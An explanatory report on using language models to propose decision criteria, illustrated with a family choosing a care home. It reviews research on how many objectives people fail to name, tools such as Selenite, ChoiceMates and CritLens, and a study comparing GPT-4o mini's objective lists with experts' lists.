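# Using language models to suggest decision criteria while people make the choice

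## What a decision criterion is, and why criteria are hard to name in an unfamiliar field

A decision criterion is a respect in which someone compares options, such as price, safety or distance from home. In decision analysis, the study of how people can choose more systematically, people list their criteria near the start, because the comparison will leave out any difference between the options that no criterion covers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such a list in seconds for almost any decision. They are therefore an obvious aid for people choosing in an unfamiliar field, who often cannot say what their choice should depend on. The person then decides which of the suggested criteria matter and which option to take.

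### The basic terms

In an invented example, a family with no experience of residential care must choose between two homes that have a room available for their mother. On scales from 0 to 100, Home A scores 80 for safety and 40 for daily contentment. Home B scores 50 for safety and 80 for contentment. Home A costs 4,000 a month and Home B 4,200.

The two homes are the alternatives, and safety, daily contentment and monthly cost are the criteria. If a neighbor or a chatbot suggests "close to a hospital", that is a candidate criterion until the family decides whether it matters.

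Decision analysts often call a criterion an objective when it has a direction, as in "minimize cost". *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) treats "criteria", "goals" and "objectives" as different names for one thing. But guidance from Oppla, a European online repository on nature-based solutions, uses "criteria" only for the measurable indicators of how well an alternative meets a broader objective.

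A weight is a number for how much an improvement of a given size on one criterion counts relative to improvements on the others. Home A is 30 points ahead on safety and Home B is 40 points ahead on contentment, but the family can't tell from the scores which lead matters more. Even if they consider safety "more important", they still have to judge whether a 30-point lead in safety matters more than a 40-point lead in contentment.

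The rest of this report also distinguishes fundamental objectives from means objectives. A decision-maker cares about a fundamental objective for its own sake in the decision at hand, and about a means objective only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. The decision-maker can tell them apart by asking why each item matters, then why that reason matters, until there is no further reason. Suppose the family writes down "plenty of staff on each floor". Staffing matters because somebody will come quickly if their mother falls, and that matters because she could otherwise lie hurt for hours. The family does not want her safe for the sake of something else, so safety is a fundamental objective and staffing is a means to it.

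*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) recommends that analysts ask clients this question about every objective on their first list, because the answers often bring up fundamental objectives the client left out. Ralph Keeney, who developed much of this approach, gives an example in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review). People who set air pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of various pollutants, but asking stakeholders what they value would bring up health, visibility and jobs.

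The same objective can be a means for one person and fundamental for another. Bond and colleagues' 2008 paper gives the example of "increase my knowledge" as a reason to study, which is a means for a student who wants only a pay raise but fundamental for one who enjoys knowing the subject. So whoever writes a list of criteria, the person making the decision still has to sort the means from the fundamental objectives. Means objectives are also useful for finding new alternatives. A family that has noticed the link between staffing and safety might ask how much it would cost them to add a carer at Home B.

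### What a good set of objectives looks like

Keeney also described the properties that a set of objectives should have before anyone uses it to compare alternatives. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, condense his account into nine. Applied to the care home, they come out like this:

| Property | What it requires | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | The set holds only objectives that the decision-maker must consider to find the best alternative | Visitor parking can go if nobody would change homes over it |
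| Controllable | The choice of alternative affects performance on the objective | "Slow her arthritis" stays out if neither home can influence it |
| Complete | The set covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | Safety and cost alone would leave out whether she is content |
| Measurable | A clear, unambiguous attribute captures each objective | "Falls per resident per year" passes; "good atmosphere" needs more work |
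| Operational | The decision-maker can get the information needed to assess each alternative | Falls per year fails if the homes will not share their records |
| Decomposable | The decision-maker can value performance on each objective separately and then add up the values | "Has a garden" fails beside "staff have time for outings" if she cannot go out alone |
| Nonredundant | No part of the decision-maker's preferences counts twice | "Safety" and "few falls" count the same harm twice |
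| Concise | Very similar objectives form one group | Food, company and activities can sit under daily contentment |
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow the wording, with little jargon | "Help with washing and dressing", not "ADL support" |

Some of these properties concern a single objective and can be checked by reading that line of the list. Others concern the whole set and are harder to judge. Decomposability is the least intuitive. The garden is worth little to the mother unless somebody can take her out to it, so the family cannot value the garden until it knows about the outings, and adding separate scores for the two would give a false total. Means objectives often cause this problem, and they also cause double counting. If the list includes "safety", "plenty of staff" and "alarm by the bed", the family will credit a well-staffed home for the same benefit more than once.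 Simon and Siebert compared language models' lists with experts' lists and found that the models' lists tend to do well on the properties of single objectives and badly on those of the whole set.

It is hard to keep a list of criteria both complete and concise. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues describe public decisions, many of them environmental, in which the list of objectives keeps growing. Specialists want all their indicators included, and stakeholders add objectives that favor the alternative they already prefer. Bond and colleagues studied what looks like the opposite problem, in which people name too few objectives. Marttunen and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting. An experienced facilitator guides a public decision and tries to include everyone's interests, whereas a person making a private decision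 usually works unaided. The family choosing a care home starts out unaided, with the problem of too few criteria, but can soon have too many if it uses a chatbot that offers twenty at a time.

### How many of their own objectives people fail to name

In 2008, Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested three groups of business students to see whether people who understand a decision can say what they want from it. Each participant wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then saw a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of those matched something they had written. A ticked item with no match counted as an objective the person had failed to name.

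| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives ticked (average) | Already named | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA program (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA program (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People in every group missed more than half of the criteria. The third group did no better than the others, even though its members were facing the decision at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder partway through.

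The missed objectives were often important to the participants. In the first group, 71% of participants had failed to name at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest. The executive students ranked the objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had named themselves, and 35% had missed the one they ranked most important. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for those they had named.

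A business case had a similar result. In 1995 Keeney began work with Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate was building from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and other groups, and let them revise their lists afterward. The managers agreed that the merged list represented what the company wanted. It had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14.

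Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions, though they think it likely. It is also unclear whether students already had all the objectives they ticked. The researchers thought it improbable that students ticked extra items to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and the ratings were high. But a student might have started to care about "alumni support" on reading the words, and the design cannot distinguish an objective that somebody already had from one that the list suggested. For students who had recently been through the choice, it is more plausible that they already had the objectives. That assumption is less safe for people with no experience of the field.

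### What helps people name more

Two years later the same researchers looked for causes and remedies. They asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them what they had missed, and asked why they had missed it. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The 2008 data supported the first explanation, since people thought of one kind of objective and then produced more of that kind. The researchers sorted the master list into four categories and found that participants in the first study had named an average of 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. If omissions had fallen evenly across categories, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36.

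Three experiments tested remedies. In one, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic. They were then given a page divided into categories, such as personal objectives while a student and professional objectives after graduating, and added an average of 4.5 more.

In the next experiment, 158 MBA students got any help at the outset instead. One group wrote their objectives on blank lines, another under category headings, and the last below four examples. Students given headings wrote longer and more specific lists than those given blank lines (12.7 objectives against 9.2), but they missed just as many items from the master list (7.9 in both groups). The group with examples did worst and missed 10.8. Three of the examples concerned the school's reputation, ranking or teaching staff, and the fourth concerned the quality of its core marketing course. Bond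 and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored people, and they point to memory research in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

Challenging people to find more objectives worked best. In the last experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.39 on average, and then reviewed the list under one of six instructions. Students who were simply asked to look for anything they had missed added 0.55 on average. Those who first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, and that most can find more, added 2.77. Setting a target raised the average further, to 3.08 for a target of three more objectives, 3.90 for six and 4.87 for nine. The added objectives were as important to the students as the ones they had started with.

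Even after the remedies that worked, people had still missed many relevant objectives on the master list. But most individual decisions have no such list, as Bond and colleagues noted in 2010. A language model can now supply something like one on request. Bond and colleagues advised people to write their own list first, try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's. That advice seems to apply to a model's list too.

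### What an unfamiliar field adds

All of these participants knew the field. The researchers chose familiar decisions because that made the omissions more telling. Neither paper tested people new to a field, so we don't know how much worse they would do. Experience may not help much with naming criteria. In the internship experiment, students who had already chosen listed 6.22 objectives and students who were still choosing listed 6.55, which is not a reliable difference.

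A newcomer is clearly worse off at the next step, which is recognizing the criteria that apply to them. The business students could look at a master list and see at once what applied to them. The family may read "few agency staff at night" without knowing what agency staff are, or whether residents fare any worse in their care. They don't have the facts that connect this item to anything they want, so they can't get past the first answer to "why does this matter?"

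The family also lacks settled preferences, so more facts would not be enough. Its members may learn everything about both homes and still not know how much privacy their mother should give up for company, because they have never had to trade one against the other. People discover some preferences only when they come across a specific detail. Suppose that on a visit to Home A the daughter learns that supper is at five and the lounge closes at eight, and remembers that her mother has eaten late and read past midnight all her life. Nobody in the family had listed "keeps her own hours" as a criterion, and a general question about values would probably not have revealed it.

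The closest support for this point in the 2008 paper is a suggestion rather than an experiment. Bond and colleagues propose that people try out an alternative when that is cheap, as with rent-to-own housing, because living with it shows them what satisfies or dissatisfies them. This complicates Keeney's advice to start with values and turn to alternatives afterward. He does allow for moving back and forth between the two, and a newcomer will have to do this a lot.

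Unsettled preferences may also be easier to influence. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gave people a dilemma between personal advancement and commitments to someone close. Some participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to act as a thinking partner. Others read a fixed set of AI-generated considerations and could not reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's stated value priorities toward personal focus. A family deciding how much of its own time and money to spend on a parent faces a similar tension. If the family asks a model what matters, some of the priorities it settles on may have come from the conversation.

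### The jobs a model can do

How much this matters depends on what the family asks the model to do. A model can propose criteria, for instance by listing what people usually compare in care homes, and it can rank them. It can help test the criteria by applying them to actual homes to see whether they capture the differences the family cares about. It can also score the homes, for example by giving Home B an 80 for contentment, and it can choose one.

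A model that is good at one of these jobs may be poor at another. *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek at every stage of DEX, a method for decisions with several criteria. The chatbots helped substantially with collecting and structuring criteria and with gathering data on the alternatives, but were not yet adequate for the process as a whole. For the first job, Oppla's guidance encourages people to ask an AI which objectives are typical of a problem like theirs, but tells them not to ask which objectives to include or exclude.

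A model's scores can decide the outcome even when people choose the criteria and weights, so letting it score the options is closer to delegation than to taking advice. People can easily hand over scoring without much thought because it can look like clerical work. If the family counts safety and contentment equally and leaves cost aside, Home B wins by 65 to 60. If the model had given Home B 65 for contentment instead of 80, Home A would have won by 60 to 57.5, even with the same criteria and weights.

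## Getting a list of candidate criteria from a model

If the family asks a chatbot which care home is better, the answer will rest on criteria that the model picked. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, show how much this can matter. They had two web research agents, which are models that search the web and write cited reports, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. In 24 of the 36 runs, the prompt also asked for special attention to long-term growth or long-term resilience, without explaining either term. Neither agent ever asked for an explanation. Six of the reports on growth named a stronger company. The four from an agent that used an OpenAI model considered risk or predictability and favored Microsoft. The other two, from an agent that used an Anthropic model, looked at how fast each company was growing and favored Alphabet.

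Someone could read either kind of report without noticing that "growth" had another reasonable meaning, which reversed the result. The study covered one task on a single day, though its models were recent. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that an agent could show people its proposed criteria before it starts the research. People using an ordinary chatbot can get much the same effect by asking for criteria first and requesting the comparison later. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, found some support for splitting up the work. They gave small or older models legal questions and compared the models' criteria with law students' criteria. The two sets matched more often when a model worked through the method in steps than when one instruction covered everything.

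People can get a first list of criteria from a model in at least three ways. They can ask for common criteria and keep asking for more, question several simulated advisers, or have the model work from documents about the alternatives.

### Asking for common criteria, then for more

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the simplest procedure into *Selenite*, a browser extension for people who are reading about an unfamiliar topic. They had first interviewed eight people about such reading. The interviewees wanted to know what to look out for before they started, but they found the lists in review articles subjective, incomplete or full of things they didn't care about. Selenite gets its list from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as follows:

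1. It sends the model a topic, such as "best baby strollers", and requests the criteria that people commonly consider. The prompt specifies that these should be relevant, come up often and cover a broad range of perspectives. Each needs a short description.
2. It requests five more that are different from the first ones, more diverse, and possibly just as important.
3. It repeats the second request until the list has about 20 criteria.
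4. It has the model rank the whole list by importance.

The user can then reorder, edit, delete or add criteria, or request more. The stroller list starts with safety and comfort, and also includes whether the seat can face the parent and whether the frame will take a car seat. A first-time parent might not know to ask about either. Bond and colleagues had some success using a similar method with people, who named more objectives when given a target number to add.

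To check Selenite's lists, Liu and colleagues chose ten topics, including washing machines, sleeping bags, birthday gifts and tools for building apps. For each, two of the researchers read the top five Google results and noted every criterion they found. These reference lists averaged 19 criteria, and Selenite's averaged 22. On average, Selenite found 95% of the criteria on the reference lists (recall 0.95), and 20% of its own criteria matched nothing on them (precision 0.80).

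The unmatched criteria may still have been useful. Precision was lowest for birthday gifts, at 0.57, partly because the web pages described most gifts in words like "fun" or "sweet", so the researchers could extract few criteria from them. Selenite's unmatched criteria for that topic included wrapping and the element of surprise, which many people would consider.

Liu and colleagues think GPT-4 had probably seen plenty of material on such common topics in training, so its high recall mostly shows that it can reproduce what reviewers usually mention. One of the few criteria it missed was whether a tropical vacation spot is friendly to LGBTQ+ travelers. Many travelers would never notice that this was missing, but some would check it first.

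In the next study, 12 people researched strollers and robot vacuums, using Selenite for one topic and no aid for the other. For each topic they read two long review pages. As they read, they wrote down the criteria they had learned about and thought important, with reasons, as if they would later have to explain the topic to a friend. They could then search for more.

| Average per person | With Selenite | Unaided |
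|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 840 seconds | 1,319 seconds |
| Valid criteria written down | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Share of the reference list covered | 73% | 30% |
| Extra searches | 2.0 | 0.3 |

With Selenite, people took 36% less time and wrote down almost twice as many criteria. But they had Selenite's list beside them as they wrote, and for both topics that list contained everything on the reference list. Someone who copied it and added plausible reasons would have scored as well as someone who had learned it. A test a week later, without the list, could have distinguished the two. The coverage figures also seem too high for the counts. The reference lists had 22 and 23 criteria, so an average of 12.9 criteria could cover at most 59% of either, unless some of them counted more than once.

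A smaller study offers better evidence that a list can tell people something useful. Eight other participants used Selenite on two assigned topics and one of their own. Four chose a topic they had already looked into, and all four found something they had not considered. One man was about to move in with his partner and had already bought a mattress. He had never thought about how much one sleeper's movements disturb the other, but he knew his situation well enough to see at once that this applied to him, and he began to reconsider his purchase. None of the eight asked for more criteria, even though they knew they could and three had worried at first that the list might leave out something important.

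The direct request suits decisions that many people have faced and written about, such as choosing a care home, so the family can expect a decent general list within a minute. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may know too little about specialized or emerging topics. Because the prompt is about what people commonly consider, the family will have to find out separately what is unusual about their mother or these two homes.

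### Questioning simulated advisers

A general list also doesn't show which kinds of people care about which criteria. Park, Song and colleagues (2026) designed *ChoiceMates* to show this. They had interviewed 14 people about unfamiliar decisions, and 12 had consulted someone who knew the field, such as a store manager or a relative. ChoiceMates imitates a group of such people.

The user describes the decision, and the model creates three to six simulated advisers. Each has a one-line description, a few favored criteria and one option it has supposedly chosen. For someone buying a first camera, one adviser might be a professional photographer who favors image quality and durability, and another a hobbyist who wants something light and easy to use. The system then looks up each option on the web and adds what it finds to the conversation. The user can question one or more advisers, have them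 debate each other, or call in new ones. The system highlights every criterion that comes up, and the user saves the ones that seem to matter. A switch controls whether the advisers' replies take the saved criteria into account.

The family could do something similar in an ordinary chatbot by asking it to answer in turn as a night carer, a resident of two years and a daughter who visits every Sunday. The night carer's answer might include how many staff are awake at three in the morning, which a visitor would have no reason to think of.

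Park and colleagues tested ChoiceMates with 12 people, who each made three unfamiliar purchases: climbing shoes, a fabric shaver and a robot vacuum. Participants used ChoiceMates for one purchase and web search for another, where they could also use ChatGPT. For the third, they used a commercial chatbot that creates its own team of agents and guides the user through the process. They had up to 20 minutes for each purchase.

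People were more confident in their decision, and more satisfied, with ChoiceMates than with web search. They rated the decision itself 6.3 out of 7 with ChoiceMates and 5.1 with web search, but with so few participants this difference was not statistically significant. The commercial chatbot scored 4.7, significantly lower than ChoiceMates. People saved an average of 7.7 criteria and options with ChoiceMates, 5.6 with web search and 6.5 with the commercial chatbot, but these differences were not significant. The study therefore provides no firm evidence that the advisers helped people find more criteria, or that the extra confidence came with better decisions. It also had no condition with a single simulated adviser, so it can't show whether the benefits came from having several.

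One participant came to see portability as an important criterion after an adviser kept bringing it up, and began asking whether other products were portable. This may have been a real discovery, or the participant may have given in to repetition.

The other danger is that people treat an invented character as someone with real experience. One participant asked an adviser how long it had used its fabric shaver. Another said that hearing from several friends with experience was more helpful than hearing from one expert, though the advisers had no experience. Park and colleagues checked 439 of the advisers' messages and found factual errors in about 2%, though an error tended to persist for the rest of the conversation. They also caution that the characters may not reflect anyone's real life. If a simulated daughter regrets choosing Home A because the staff were short with her, the family might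 add "how staff treat relatives" to its candidate criteria, but her story is not evidence about Home A.

Simulated advisers suit decisions that affect several people differently, or on which experienced people disagree. Park and colleagues did not design ChoiceMates primarily for high-stakes decisions, but they suggest that people could use it to explore them early on. For the choice of a care home, that means using the advisers to add criteria to the list and getting the facts from someone else.

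### What newer studies add

The tests of Selenite and ChoiceMates, from 2023 and early 2024, used GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. The newer studies below are relevant to getting a varied list, though they do not repeat Selenite's coverage test.

One of them, *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison that was missing from the ChoiceMates study. In it, 100 people had a choice of 12 films, half of them from genres they didn't usually like. A single simulated film fan with a profile much like the participant's own explained the recommendations to half of the group. The others heard from three, each of whom resembled them in one respect, such as taste or personality, and differed in others. The people with three advisers found the recommendations more novel and scored higher on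 a standard measure of diversity. But the three advisers were also less like the user, so either their number or that difference could explain the result. A family that wants to try this should probably ask for advisers who differ from its members as well as from each other.

Asking the same question again in a new chat is a poor way to widen a list. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when someone asks for fitness product ideas in a hundred fresh sessions, the same needs and kinds of product keep coming back. It helps to assign the model a particular perspective, or to have it draft short ideas and then revise them to be bolder and more distinct. Using both methods together produced the most diverse ideas, which were more diverse than people's own. This suggests that simulated advisers and repeated requests for something different would work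 well together, though criteria may behave differently from product ideas.

Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much either. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers gave similar answers, which leaned heavily toward digital technology. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas stayed within the same range. If the same is true of criteria, three chatbots agreeing on a list for the care home is weaker confirmation than three people agreeing, because the chatbots could all leave out the same thing.

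### Starting from documents

Reviews, inspection reports and contracts are one place to look, because they contain details about the actual alternatives. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *CritLens* to find criteria in reviews, using GPT-5.2. One of the experts they consulted was a procurement executive whose team had tried having ChatGPT analyze product reviews. The resulting reports talked about reasonable prices and good quality and left out the details the executive cared about. CritLens works like this:

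1. The user states a goal, and the model drafts a tree of criteria from the goal alone. The tree has four to six broad criteria, each with two to four narrower ones.
2. The system cuts the reviews into short passages and groups those with similar meanings.
3. The model judges how well each group fits each of the narrower criteria and assigns it to the best match. If no criterion fits well enough, the passages in the group count as uncovered, as do passages that belong to no group.
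4. The system displays all the passages on a map, with the uncovered ones in gray and keywords over the places where they cluster. The user selects a cluster that looks interesting.
5. The model summarizes the selected passages and proposes two or three new criteria. A new criterion joins the tree only if the user confirms it.

Wu and colleagues define the tree's coverage as the share of passages that at least one criterion covers. In both of their case studies, coverage started below 60%.

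In the first, the procurement executive was choosing a printer for a remote team, with thousands of reviews to draw on. The model's first tree had 15 narrow criteria, including Wi-Fi stability and color quality, and covered 59.1% of the passages. The executive selected 158 uncovered passages from the densest gray area and found that most were about printheads that clogged, failed or cost money to clean. The stated goal had not mentioned printheads. When the executive added "printhead reliability" as a criterion, the printer in second place moved into first. Another cluster led to a criterion about paper jams. After 13 rounds, coverage had reached 68.3%, the top three printers were no longer changing places, and the executive stopped.

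Even a good list of criteria will never cover everything in the reviews, because reviews include stories and complaints about delivery that have no bearing on the choice. A coverage of 59% therefore does not mean that 41% of the criteria were missing. Wu and colleagues advise against treating higher coverage as always better. The figure is most useful as a reason to check what the list leaves out.

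The second case shows a risk of relying on reviews. A management professor was choosing a Paris hotel for executives on a business trip. Four of the model's criteria, including distance to meetings and space to work in the room, matched no reviews. The professor deleted them, concluding that the model had merely inferred them from the words "business trip". Deleting distance is hard to justify, because reviewers could not have known where these executives would be meeting. The lack of reviews therefore doesn't show that distance is unimportant, and anyone could check it on a map. The same thing could happen with care homes. Relatives who visit in the afternoon may write most of the reviews, and they would have little to report about the nights. If the family finds nothing on night staffing, it should keep the criterion and ask the homes.

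The evidence for CritLens is thin. The people in both case studies had helped to design it. Eight students agreed that it helped them discover criteria (4.1 out of 5 on average), but they found the keywords on the map hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues did not compare it with a direct request to the same model. *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025) describes another system that builds criteria from documents. In its test, a model chose between one of the system's criteria and one from an unrelated text. The model picked the system's criterion about 95% of the time, but this reveals little because any criterion roughly on topic would have passed.

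Starting from documents suits decisions where people have plenty of text about the alternatives and missing a detail could have serious consequences. One student thought an ordinary chat would be more efficient for small purchases. The family doesn't need special software for a few dozen reviews and two inspection reports. It can paste them into a chatbot with its current list and ask which passages fit none of the criteria. Wu and colleagues did not test this shortcut, so somebody should also read the original passages.

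People who have no documents and little idea of what they want can start from examples. In *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025), the user describes a decision, and a model invents options that challenge the user's first criteria. The user picks among them, and the model infers up to six criteria that might explain the picks. The user then rates these, drops some and redefines the rest. The family could ask a model to describe several imaginary care homes and see which appeal to them. This may be easier than answering a general question about values.

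### A request for the care-home decision

A request can use all of these methods, but it has to include the facts that a general list would leave out, most importantly the situation, the people the decision affects and the known constraints. Without them, the model can only list what matters to an average family.

The family will probably forget some of these facts, so it helps if the model asks questions before suggesting anything. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who answered a model's questions came up with more diverse ideas than people who received the model's ideas all at once. A model's suggestions narrowed people's ideas in one experiment but not in a second one about new products. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested an assistant that questions programmers about their designs. Nine participants said it raised considerations they had not thought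 of, and one estimated they would have missed at least five decisions without it. Neither study was about choosing criteria for a personal decision, but answering questions would take the family only a few minutes. Before anyone visited Home A, a question about their mother's normal evening might have revealed that she eats late and reads past midnight.

After writing down its own ideas, the family could send something like this:

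> We are choosing between two care homes for our mother, and none of us has done this before. She has arthritis and can't go out alone. She has always lived in her own house.
>
> The decision affects her most. It also affects my brother, who will pay part of the cost, and me, because I will visit twice a week and don't drive.
>
> Each home has one room available, and we have to decide within three weeks. We can't pay more than 4,300 a month.
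>
> First, ask us up to six questions, one at a time, about her daily life and what worries us. Then list about ten criteria to consider. For each one, explain in plain words what it means, which of us it affects, and how we could check it at each home. Don't rank the criteria, score the homes or recommend one.

The last sentence limits the model to proposing criteria. The family can then ask for five more criteria, different from the first ten, that could matter as much, and repeat this until the answers only reword existing ones. They can also ask what a night carer or a long-term resident would add. Once they have the inspection reports and reviews, they can paste them in and ask which passages the list doesn't cover.

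## How model-written lists compare with those of experts

After a few rounds of requests, the family may have twenty or thirty candidate criteria and no way to tell whether the list is good. Researchers have a similar difficulty, because the right criteria for a personal decision depend on the person. Simon and Siebert therefore tested a model on decisions by organizations and public bodies, for which decision analysts had already published sets of objectives.

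### A test against six published analyses

The six analyses, all published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, dealt with evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers, energy use in the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity planning, automated driving, and choosing which early-stage drugs to develop. Each paper explains how its objectives came about and argues for them, so Simon and Siebert considered its list a reasonable benchmark.

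For each decision, Simon and Siebert gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, two prompts. The simple prompt was a one-sentence request that anyone might write, plus an instruction to begin each objective with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt added definitions of Keeney's nine properties and asked for fundamental objectives rather than means objectives. They described the decisions in their own words to make the model less likely to reproduce the published papers.

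Simon and Siebert separately rated all twelve lists on how well they satisfied each property, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their ratings were very similar, and they settled the differences. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the ratings and suggested a few changes. One author, for example, explained that the objectives missing from the model's lists were relatively unimportant, so Simon and Siebert raised the scores for completeness.

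| Property | Median of the 12 lists | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Controllable | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Measurable | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Operational | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Essential | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Nonredundant | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Complete | 2.75 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Concise | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The top four properties can be checked one objective at a time. The lower five, apart from "essential", concern the whole set of objectives. No list scored above 4 on any of those five except completeness.

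The model's lists for the energy and drug decisions got the highest scores for completeness, even though Simon co-wrote the energy paper and Siebert the drug paper, which might have made them harsh judges of a rival list.

Completeness also varied far more than the other properties. The energy lists scored 6 and 5.5, possibly because the original objectives came from public documents that the model had seen in training. Both evacuation lists scored 1.5, with no objectives for risks to rescuers, effects on friends and relatives, or disruption to the building's use. By contrast, Selenite's lists for strollers and washing machines covered almost everything that reviewers mention. A model's coverage therefore seems to depend heavily on how much people have written about the decision. Choosing a care home is closer to choosing a stroller in this respect, so the family can expect fewer gaps than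 in the evacuation lists.

Even the weak lists could be useful. Keeney, who wrote the evacuation paper, called both of the model's evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create". But he would not have used either to evaluate alternatives, because they mixed means objectives with fundamental ones.

### Why the lists do badly as sets

Means objectives caused much of the redundancy and made many of the lists impossible to decompose. For automated driving, the model's objectives included "Minimize Response Time" and "Minimize False Positives and Negatives". Both matter because they make the car safer, so a list that also includes safety counts the same benefit more than once. The value of one objective also depends on the other, since fast reactions help much less in a car that often mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian.

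Each of these objectives looks fine by itself. Response time is easy to understand and measure, and engineers can improve it. A family that checks its list line by line could miss the same kind of overlap.

The lists were also long. Eleven of the twelve had 20 objectives, with similar ones left ungrouped.

The lists scored low for completeness because they left out whole concerns. The driving lists had nothing on speed or comfort, and the simple prompt's list for assessing soldiers left out motivation, resilience and work ethic. Simon and Siebert counted a list as complete even if it left out a fundamental objective, as long as a set of means objectives in the list fully covered it, so the use of means objectives doesn't explain the low scores.

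The detailed prompt included an instruction to avoid means objectives, but the model kept producing them. Scores were higher than with the simple prompt in 15 of 54 cases, ten of them by only half a point, and lower in six. The list for the driving decision improved most. It shrank from 20 objectives to 15 and contained fewer means objectives, which raised its nonredundancy score from 2 to 3.5.

Simon and Siebert suggest that decision analysts understand the distinction between fundamental and means objectives well, but that it may be too rare elsewhere for a model to have learned it properly. The prompts also described the decision in only a sentence and gave almost no information about who was making it, which can determine whether an objective is fundamental. In the energy example, many officials would treat a less vulnerable fuel supply as fundamental, but for the department as a whole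 it is a means of carrying out missions and keeping people safe.

### Step-by-step guidance and expert criticism

Simon and Siebert tried two further techniques on the cybersecurity and drug decisions. The first was step-by-step guidance, which added nine devices that Keeney recommends for helping people express their objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal alternative. The second was criticism, in which they told the model what was wrong with its first list and asked for a revision. They could point out that two objectives were not decomposable, for example, but could not suggest better wording.

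Each cell below gives the score for the cybersecurity list, then the score for the drug list.

| Property | Detailed prompt only | With guidance | With criticism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 2.5 / 4 | 4.5 / 4 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Complete | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 4.5 | 4 / 4.5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5 / 3 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 2 / 3 | 4.5 / 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
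| Concise | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3.5 / 3 | 4.5 / 5 |

Neither technique reduced the overlap between objectives much when used alone, but the combination reduced it a lot. Simon and Siebert measured the overall improvement with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when a score from either group is equally likely to be the higher one, and 1 when every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. It was 0.17 for guidance, 0.23 for criticism and 0.39 for the two together. The improvement from the simple prompt to the detailed one was only 0.06.

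Using both techniques reduced each list from 20 objectives to six. Completeness rose by a point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drugs, so most of the original 20 can't have covered much that the final six did not.

This test covered only two decisions, and the people who wrote the criticism also rated the results. Writing the criticism also took expertise that the family doesn't have. Simon and Siebert say that a layperson could not easily supply it, and their recommended four-step procedure has people rather than the model deal with overlap. Still, the family could spot some problems without training, such as three items on the list that are all about falls.

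### Which model the scores describe

Every list that Simon and Siebert scored came from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o. However, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal, names GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 as if the researchers had rated lists from all of them. A summary by the Kogod School of Business at Simon's university does the same.

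Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on other companies' models, but only to check whether the main results held. They report that they broadly held, except that Gemini's lists were shorter. Its list for defense energy had just six objectives, which made it easier to read, but two of them, "Maximize the use of renewable energy sources" and "Minimize reliance on fossil fuels", are nearly the same.

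No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model, so the scores are good evidence about a small model from 2024 but weaker evidence about the chatbot the family would use today.

### What experts ask for and models leave out

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that experts, ordinary users and models wrote for the same tasks. The criteria were for grading a chatbot's answers rather than for choosing between alternatives. A list of such criteria is called a rubric and often consists of yes-or-no checks.

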